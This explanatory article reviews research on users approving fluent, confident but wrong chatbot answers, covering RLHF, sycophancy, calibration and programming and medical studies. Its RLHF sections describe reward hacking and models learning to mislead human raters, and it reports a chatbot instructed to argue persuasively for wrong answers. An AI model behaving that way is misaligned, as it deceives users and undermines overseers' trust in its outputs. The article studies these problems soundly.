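# User preference for fluent, confident AI answers that are wrong

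## What is approval of an AI answer, and how can it part from accuracy?

People who use AI chatbots sometimes accept wrong answers, and sometimes prefer them to right ones, because the wrong answers are fluent and sound confident. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to generate text, and its output is usually grammatical and confident whether or not it is true. A reader who knows the subject may catch an error, but people mostly ask about things they don't know, so they have to judge an answer by qualities they can see, such as how well it reads and how confident it sounds.

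A person's approval of an answer can affect other users too, because the companies that build language models collect people's reactions to answers and train on them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce answers people tend to rate highly. This should make models more accurate if people approve of answers that are correct, but it could make models better at appearing right if people approve of answers that only look correct. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists all have evidence on which of these happens, and they dispute some of it.

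The verified quality of an answer is how good it is according to a check that does not depend on the user's impression. The check may be a set of tests for a program, or the majority verdict of several careful readers with no time limit for a question about a long document. Such checks can be wrong, but not because the answer impressed the user. Perceived quality is how good the answer seems to the user. Approval is any favourable signal the user gives, such as rating the answer highly, choosing it over another, giving it a thumbs-up, or accepting it as correct. Nobody can observe perceived quality directly, so approval serves as an imperfect measure of it. Some users give a thumbs-up out of politeness, and many never give feedback.

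Users' approval of an answer can differ from its accuracy for good reasons. A correct answer may be unreadable or may address a question the user did not ask, and accuracy hardly applies to a poem or a word of comfort. The troubling cases are those in which a question has a correct answer and the user wants it but approves of a wrong one.

### Fluency, confidence and agreement

Suppose a user asks, "Water boils hotter up in the mountains, so how much less time does my pasta need?" The premise is false, because water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the pasta needs longer. People often confuse three properties of the reply that may affect how the user receives it.

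Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, whether or not it is true. Confidence is how sure it sounds, and agreement is how far it matches what the user already believes. Each can vary independently. If a user thinks water boils hotter at high altitude, the answer "Boil less hot up high, pasta need more minute, certain" is clumsy, confident, contrary to the user's belief, and right. "You may well be correct that the water is hotter, in which case a minute or two less would probably do" is fluent, unsure, agreeable, and wrong. When an experiment finds that people liked a wrong answer, it matters which of these properties the answer had, because making a model state its doubts, for example, does not reduce its tendency to agree with users.

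Sycophancy is agreement at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when the stance conflicts with fact or sound judgement. The pasta question implies such a stance, because it assumes without asking that water boils hotter at altitude. Their definition excludes errors of ignorance, in which a model would have got the physics wrong for any user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a false claim, from genuine agreement, in which the user is right, and from praise directed at the user. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can't tell the first two apart. If the correct result of a sum is 6, for example, replying "5" to a user who proposed 5 is sycophantic agreement, while replying "6" to a user who proposed 6 is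 genuine agreement.

Hedging means using words that mark an answer as uncertain, as in "the treaty was probably signed in 1648". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measure the confidence such words express by asking people to rate how sure a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100.

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on ten days, and sees rain on eight of them, is well calibrated. To measure miscalibration, researchers commonly group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers and gets 60 right is off by 30 percentage points.

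Users of a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that got 60 of 100 answers right and attached "I am 60% sure" to every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would not know which 40 to distrust. Tao and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give. The owner has not mentioned the dog's weight, so a reliable model should ask for it and give no figure. The paper defines abstention more broadly, to include replies that only communicate uncertainty or caveats. The narrower sense is more useful for studying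 approval, because a hedged answer, unlike an abstention, gives the user something to act on.

### How approval becomes training

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Human approval enters at the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator, a person hired to judge answers, reads a prompt and two or more candidate answers and marks which is best. The records of these choices are called preference data. A record that an annotator preferred answer A to answer B does not show how strong the preference was, or whether the annotator chose A for its facts or for its tidy layout.

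Annotators are too slow and expensive to judge every answer a model writes in training, so developers next train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and a common choice for linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each should win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted percentages fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula doesn't include truth, so the reward model will favor an assured tone if annotators do. If they reward accuracy, it will pick up whatever signs of accuracy it can detect.

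In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. How much a habit grows depends on how strongly it was associated with high scores at the start.

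Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: what developers actually want, such as a correct program; the rating a person gives, typically alone and short of time; and the automatic score that replaces the person during training. Because the score imitates human ratings, it has their weaknesses too. A language model that learns to exploit the score may therefore also learn to fool human raters, even if no one intends it.

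Real pipelines are more complicated than this outline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating both preference data and reward models. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from human comparisons; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, names Direct Preference Optimization as the main method of this kind. Training on verifiable rewards is a more important departure, because a unit test or a proof checker supplies the score instead of human raters. Shapira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rewards bad answers has been specified wrongly, whereas a bias in a learned reward reflects what the raters preferred.

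### Buttons, leaderboards and live tests

Annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues for training on user feedback for this reason. User feedback means signals from people using a product for their own purposes. These include a thumbs-up or a heart on a message, as well as actions the user never thought of as a verdict, such as carrying on the conversation or coming back the next day. Such signals are plentiful and cheap to collect, but they are less directly a judgement of accuracy than an annotator's choice, since nobody asked the user to assess anything.

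Approval also decides which models look best to the public. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site computes its rankings from these votes with the Bradley-Terry system, the statistical model that underlies many reward models, and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Hiding the names keeps a famous brand from influencing voters, but polished writing can still sway them, and they need not check either answer before voting. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, so votes can influence which version they release. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in *Chatbot Arena*, a presentation of the project.

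Before a release, companies also run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare how the groups respond. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users, which measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the company assigns versions at random and the groups are large, a difference in approval is good evidence that the new version caused it, but much weaker evidence that the new version is more often right.

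### When approval rises and accuracy does not

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct. If evaluators accept 20 of a model's 40 wrong answers, the rate is 50%.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, and 60 are right. Users approve 90% of the right answers (54) and 50% of the wrong ones (20), so approval is 74%. Developers then retrain the model, and its wrong answers become more convincing. Users now approve 70% of the wrong answers (28), which raises approval to 82%, although accuracy is still 60%.

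The developers see approval rise by eight points on their dashboard. They would have seen the same gain if the false-positive rate had stayed at 50% and right answers had risen from 60 to 80 in 100. If wrong answers had become more convincing while right answers fell to 20 in 100, approval would have stayed at 74%.

| Case | Right answers, of 100 | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval | Share of approved answers that are right |
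|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 54 | 20 | 74% | 73% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 60 | 54 | 28 | 82% | 66% |
| Model more accurate | 80 | 72 | 10 | 82% | 88% |
| Less accurate, wrong answers more convincing | 20 | 18 | 56 | 74% | 24% |

Users who act on approved answers should care about the last column, which nobody can compute from approval alone. When users approve more wrong answers, training a model on approval also rewards accuracy less. At the starting point, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 points. Once users approve 70% of wrong answers, the gain is only 20 points.

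The example holds fixed how often users accept right answers, but in real training a more persuasive manner may also lead users to accept right answers they would otherwise have doubted, which would be a benefit. Whether persuasion helps or harms on balance depends on how much it raises acceptance of right answers compared with wrong ones, and someone has to check the answers to find that out.

### Which answers users can check

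Checking an answer sometimes takes less effort than producing it. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, lists running a piece of code, redoing a calculation on a calculator, and clicking a link to see whether the page exists. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a clear example, because a puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check, and notes that the reverse can also happen. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but learning whether it benefits people would take years.

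A diagnosis or a reading of a contract is usually hard to check, and time may not reveal a mistake. Economists call services like these credence goods, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a driver whose car needed a small adjustment but got a new engine. The car runs, so the driver is satisfied and has no way of telling that the engine was unnecessary. Someone who follows a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis and recovers anyway is in much the same position, as is someone who relies on a wrong reading of a contract clause that is never disputed.

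Whether a user can check an answer depends on the user and the circumstances. A patient with medical training may recognize a bad diagnosis, and a beginner may be unable to tell whether a program's output is correct. Preparation also makes checking easier. In Wei's example, a competition problem, an answer key makes checking immediate. Even when a user can't check an answer, its quality can still be measured. A panel of physicians can often settle whether a diagnosis was sound, but no user will pay for that to check an ordinary question.

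Quick checks can also cover less than they appear to. A program may run on the three inputs its user tried and fail on a fourth, and a link may lead to a real page that does not support the claim. Many answers mix parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. A dog owner who supplies the dog's weight can check the multiplication in the reply, but not whether 5 mg per kilogram was the right prescription.

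## Do people choose wrong chatbot answers over correct human ones?

In the best-known study outside medicine to compare chatbot answers with human ones, programmers chose the human answer about two-thirds of the time. They also overlooked many of the chatbot's errors, and most of the chatbot answers they chose were wrong. Other studies, including one in the journal NEJM AI, cover medical answers.

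In the programming study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the model GPT-3.5. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the person who asked can mark one reply as accepted. The researchers balanced conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and included both popular and obscure ones. They kept ChatGPT's first reply to each question without asking follow-up questions.

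### How often ChatGPT was wrong

Two of the researchers labelled the replies sentence by sentence, which took about 216 hours. They compared each reply with the accepted human answer and consulted documentation, tutorials and blog posts. Before dividing up the work, they labelled a shared batch and reached an agreement score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

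The researchers found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. They used a strict standard, counting an answer as incorrect if it had a single factual, conceptual, coding or terminology error, so an answer with working code and one misused term would fail. They also judged 77% of the answers wordy, meaning they contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

Many of the errors would have been hard to spot at a glance. The most common, found in 54% of the incorrect answers, was misunderstanding the question. One person asked about a web page that did not show its file upload option. The fix was to add an identifier to the upload field, but ChatGPT suggested setting the file path and finding the file on the computer. Of the errors in the code itself, only 2% were syntax errors, which a code editor flags immediately. Wrong logic made up 48%, and misused or invented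 functions 39%.

ChatGPT's answers also sounded more certain than the human ones, mostly because they expressed less doubt. In a separate sample of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", in ChatGPT's answers. Words of certainty, such as "always", were no more common than in the human answers. The human answers also more often included warnings about a solution's side effects.

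### What twelve programmers preferred

For the user study, Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 people by word of mouth: seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one professional software engineer. They drew eight questions at random from the 517. ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly and three correctly.

Each participant saw ChatGPT's answer and the human answer to a question, one after the other in random order. The answers were unlabeled and formatted identically. Participants rated both for correctness and other qualities, then said which they preferred. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant had 20 minutes in total and covered about five questions, which gave 56 pairs of ratings across all participants.

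Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They rated the human answers as more concise, more useful and more correct, with an average correctness score of 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2 for ChatGPT's. But they failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though they could test what they read.

News reports sometimes reversed these results. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) reported that people were more likely to trust ChatGPT's answers because it was so polite and well-spoken. In the interviews, some participants did give politeness as a reason, but only for a minority of choices.

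The 77% figure covers only the third of choices that went to ChatGPT, so it does not mean that participants preferred wrong answers 77% of the time. Multiplying the two percentages shows that they chose wrong ChatGPT answers about 27% of the time.

Whether 77% is surprising depends on how often ChatGPT was wrong overall. If participants rated each of the eight questions equally often, ChatGPT's answer would have been wrong in 35 of the 56 pairs, or 62.5%, and choosing at random would have produced about the same share of wrong answers among the ChatGPT picks. On the same assumption, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in about 15 of the 35 pairs where it was wrong, or 43%, and the human answer in the rest. These are rough estimates, because participants could skip unfamiliar questions and most did not reach all eight.

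By the same arithmetic, participants chose ChatGPT in only about four of the 21 pairs where it was right, so they chose its answers more often when they were wrong. It seems much more likely that one or two of the five wrong answers happened to be persuasive, or that the human answers to the other three questions happened to be very good, than that participants preferred wrong answers. Eight questions are too few to tell, and repeated judgements from 12 people are much weaker evidence than 56 independent ones would be.

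Some of the choices may also have been reasonable, since a programmer could sensibly prefer a thorough answer with a small error to a terse one with none. The researchers did not grade the human answers as they graded ChatGPT's. They treated the accepted answer as the standard, but acceptance on Stack Overflow is itself a form of approval by the person who asked.

Another weakness is that participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time. Someone who distrusted chatbots could have rated an answer lower because of its source, and someone who liked them could have rated it higher.

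### The reasons they gave

In interviews afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants said correctness influenced their preferences, and eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness or completeness. Of the six who mentioned language style, four liked ChatGPT's structured, polite manner and two liked the casual manner of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

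When asked why they had missed errors, seven participants pointed to ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it. A study this small could easily fail to detect such a relation.

Interviews are also weak evidence of what swayed people, because the participants were explaining their mistakes after the fact and nobody had varied the politeness or completeness of an answer while keeping its content the same. Experiments on a chatbot's manner have given mixed results. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness made people taking a difficult quiz less susceptible to a chatbot's errors. But McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification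 tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong.

The programming study's error rate is badly out of date, because current models are far better at programming than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4, the stronger model available at the time, 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered only six correctly. Because that test left out the questions GPT-3.5 had got right, it doesn't give an overall error rate for GPT-4. People may still find errors hard to spot, as the study's participants did. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain could be easier or harder to notice.

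### When a chatbot argues for the wrong answer

People who consult a chatbot don't usually have an expert's answer to compare with the chatbot's, but they may have an answer of their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot could talk people out of their own answers.

Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and students got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

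In one experiment with 420 students, the last question was always one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong option. This is close to a choice between a wrong chatbot answer and a correct human one, except that the human answer was the student's own.

Jones and colleagues also varied what happened on the four questions before the last one. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their correct answer on the last question after talking to the chatbot.

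| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students gave up a correct answer somewhat more often when the chatbot had been wrong every time (48% versus 38%), though the gap is small enough to be chance. They couldn't know its record, and apparently learned little about its reliability from how it argued. Feedback helped a great deal when the chatbot had been unreliable. When it had been reliable, feedback gave students good reason to trust it, and two thirds of them accepted a wrong answer from it. That case is arguably more relevant to current chatbots, which are right often enough to earn trust but still make mistakes.

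Much of the effect came from the conversation itself. Among students who saw only a one-line message stating the chatbot's answer, with no argument, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Most students in both groups kept their correct answer, so there is no sign here that they generally preferred the chatbot's view to their own.

Students were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues ended with a question on which the student had little confidence, and gave no feedback. About nine in ten students switched to the chatbot's side, and the chatbot did no better when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Many of these students were close to guessing, so a good number might have switched anyway.

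When students felt sure of their answers, the truth did affect whether the chatbot could persuade them. In the first two experiments, each student's first conversation with the chatbot was about a question they had answered with high confidence. When the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 57% of the time if it argued for a wrong one.

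Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, so the results probably overstate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot's accidental mistakes would be. Such a chatbot might back down when challenged, hedge, or correct itself.

In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared chatbot advisers with human ones, who were other participants. People sided with their adviser 83% of the time when it was a chatbot and 65% of the time when it was a human. The human advisers were not experts, so this is good evidence that a chatbot can be more persuasive than an ordinary human adviser. But nobody had to choose between a wrong chatbot and a correct person, so the experiment doesn't show which they would prefer.

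### Preferences without a check on correctness

Several other studies have asked people to choose between AI and human work, with varied results. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with matched human answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-sounding in 93% of comparisons, but chose it as the one they would like or endorse in 60%. They were not asked whether the answers were correct, so they may have preferred the AI answers because those answers were better.

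Presentation can also decide which answer people choose when they see little difference in substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants assessed a human and an AI that identified language demeaning to disabled people, explained the problem and suggested corrections. Participants agreed with the two about equally often on individual sentences, but 44% preferred the AI overall, 23% preferred the human, and the rest had no preference. The paper attributes the AI's lead to its style and structure. Choosing the one that is easier to read is reasonable if both were equally accurate, but the evidence that they were is the participants' own opinion.

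By contrast, respondents in *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) favoured the human answer on 12 of 16 mathematics questions and the AI answer on one. The authors' own students had asked them these questions over the years, and respondents saw both answers to each without being told which was which. The human answers came from experienced teachers, which makes this a harder test for AI than a comparison with answers posted online. The test is also older, and AI has become much better at mathematics since.

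For teachers in Sierra Leone, the alternative to AI was web search. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), independent teachers rated web search results and a chatbot's responses to real queries from other teachers. The raters could look things up, but not by asking a chatbot. They judged that 10% of the AI responses contained inaccurate information, against 31% of the search results. The researchers separately confirmed at least three fabrications or similar errors in a random sample of 100 AI responses. A teacher who chose the chatbot over web search might therefore have been choosing the more accurate source, even though it was sometimes wrong.

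A study can show that people prefer wrong AI answers only if someone has checked the answers. Kabir and colleagues checked ChatGPT's, and their participants probably still preferred the human answer to a wrong ChatGPT answer more often than not. The participants chose wrong answers often enough to cause problems in real software, but 12 programmers judging GPT-3.5 are weak evidence of how often that happens now. The evidence that people miss errors is stronger because it also comes from much larger experiments by Jones and colleagues.

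## Do people trust a chatbot's wrong medical answers as much as a doctor's?

In the main experiment on this question, lay people rated a language model's inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and said they were about as likely to follow them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 anonymous questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. The paper was published in NEJM AI in 2025, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, well before ChatGPT.

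Four practising physicians then judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody said no and at most two said maybe. By that standard, 56% of the answers were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy. Not all the low-accuracy answers were plainly wrong, because the group included answers that got three maybes and a yes.

### How lay people rated the answers

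Shekar and colleagues recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read 10 questions, each with one answer drawn at random from 30 answers from doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, which is about chance, yet they rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

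In the second, participants did not know where the answers came from. They imagined being the patient, said whether each answer was valid, and rated it on other measures from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for the 96 people who passed the screening.

| Measure | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
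| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, by more than chance would explain. The inaccurate AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on the same three measures, but those gaps could be due to chance, as could all the differences in the last three rows. A study of this size can't show that people trusted the inaccurate answers and the doctors' answers equally, but I see no sign in these numbers that participants were wary of the inaccurate ones.

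Participants accepted 87% of the inaccurate answers and 95% of the accurate ones, so a participant's verdict was very weak evidence of whether an answer was accurate. Someone who judged all 150 of GPT-3's answers at these rates would have accepted about 80 of the 84 accurate answers and 57 of the 66 inaccurate ones. About 58% of the answers they accepted would have been accurate, barely more than the 56% from accepting everything.

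Participants' stated intentions are weaker evidence than their ratings of the answers. None of them had the condition in question, and someone with a sick child might be more careful, or more desperate. The survey also didn't help them check anything, unlike a Penn State experiment on false health claims that supplied a fact-checking tool.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The labels mostly made little difference. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the inaccurate ones. I don't see an obvious reason for this difference, and with about 33 people per label, it could easily be due to chance.

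### Were the doctors' answers any better?

Rating a chatbot's answers as highly as a doctor's is alarming only if the doctor's answers were good. To check this, Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to grade the doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing which was which. The six found no significant difference in accuracy, strength or completeness. Three of the original four physicians, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers lower on all three measures.

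This complicates the main result, because the physicians who sorted GPT-3's answers into accurate and inaccurate were the ones who knew an AI had written them. Some of the "inaccurate" answers might have passed a blind review. The blind and unblinded graders were different people, so the difference in their ratings may partly reflect how strict each person was. Even so, I would put less weight on the 44% figure than on the finding that lay people barely distinguished the two groups of answers.

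The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison. PsyPost, a psychology news site, pointed out that doctors usually contribute to such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough. Their answers averaged 47 words, compared with 44 for the accurate AI answers and 40 for the inaccurate ones, so they weren't weak because they were shorter.

However, participants in the second experiment found the doctors' answers harder to understand. They rated their understanding of these at 3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for both kinds of AI answer. In one example, a football player asked how to tape their hands to prevent injury. The doctor's reply was full of typing errors but warned that tape can roll up into a tight ring and cut off circulation. GPT-3's reply was neatly written and suggested taping the fingers together and covering the palms, but it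 didn't include that warning.

Fluency therefore seems a more likely explanation than confidence. In several of the paper's sample answers, GPT-3 hedged where the doctor was definite. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". The study did not vary fluency separately, so it can't show which explanation is right.

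### When clinicians preferred the chatbot

Clinicians had already strongly preferred chatbot replies in an earlier study. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public, and put them to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in December 2022. Three licensed health professionals compared each physician's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing the source, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

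The raters also judged 78.5% of the chatbot's replies to be good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. They found 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The physicians' brevity is a problem for this comparison, because their replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the preference by looking only at the longest quarter of physician replies, and raters still chose the chatbot 62% of the time. But the check reduced the difference in length and still left a large one, since a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to get into that quarter, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies ran to at least 168.

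The study did not test whether ChatGPT gives better medical advice than doctors, though it has a reputation for showing that it does. Raters considered accuracy as part of overall quality, but nobody checked the replies separately for errors or invented facts. No patients took part, and the raters were coauthors of the paper. A rater could also prefer a reply they had scored lower for quality. In one exchange, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician replied with a bare list of warning signs. The raters gave that reply a slightly higher average quality score than the chatbot's, yet all three preferred the chatbot's.

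Lay people react much as the clinicians did. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, sampled 65 of the same questions and showed each of 1,454 people one reply, labelled, correctly or not, as a chatbot's or a physician's. The chatbot's replies scored 3.94 out of 5 for quality when correctly labelled and 4.19 when labelled as a physician's. The physicians' replies scored 3.22 when correctly labelled and 3.10 when labelled as a chatbot's. So the text affected ratings far more than the label did. Trained coders who did not know who had written each reply found the physicians' replies much more hurried.

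Patients of a real health system had similar preferences. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of an advisory committee at Duke University Health System, nearly all of them current or former patients there. They read replies to three made-up messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a worry about possible cancer on a scan. On average, they were 0.30 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with replies drafted by GPT-3.5 than with replies written by physicians. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that an AI had written the reply than when told that their clinician had.

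Physicians at Duke had reviewed the AI drafts for accuracy and changed little, so these patients were not choosing wrong answers. They may have liked the drafts for their length and detail. Although the survey was large, it used only six replies, two for each message, so its results are hard to generalise to what clinicians usually write.

A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which the medical reference service epocrates summarises, also examined length. Thirty people rated their satisfaction with AI replies at 3.96 and with clinicians' replies at 3.05, but the AI replies were nearly six times as long. People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but the length of the AI replies made no difference. One possible explanation is that very short replies annoy people, but extra length stops mattering past a certain point.

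*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of advice on medicines, found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT despite giving shorter replies (a median of 77 words against 186). The evaluators recognised the chatbot's replies almost every time, so prejudice against AI may have helped the physicians.

### What people decide after asking a chatbot

All of these studies asked people what they thought of an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, instead measured whether people reached the right decision. The trial gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions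 they had in mind.

Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

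When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

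Some of the loss came at the start of the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. In two other cases, people described symptoms of the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency, since both people mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. But only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, an important clue that a doctor would have asked the first about.

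Doctors rely heavily on asking patients questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers immediately, using whatever the patient typed, skips much of that questioning.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants named one in their final answers only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers were right 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

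This fits the ratings in Shekar and colleagues' study, where people could hardly tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. But participants also often dropped correct suggestions, so too much trust doesn't fully explain the result. A few seem to have judged the AI by its manner, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom to test the model.

If a model gives a sensible reply to an incomplete description of symptoms, the user may reasonably rate it highly and still stay at home with a medical emergency. In a survey afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had made no better decisions. A company looking only at that survey would have concluded that its product was helping. Users of the other two models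 were no more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act a part, and might have been more forthcoming about real symptoms. The models are also old, since the trial ran from August to October 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, which would address the first loss more directly than the second. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. But their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult, so testing a new model on simulated patients would not show whether the problem has gone.

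### How often newer chatbots get health questions wrong

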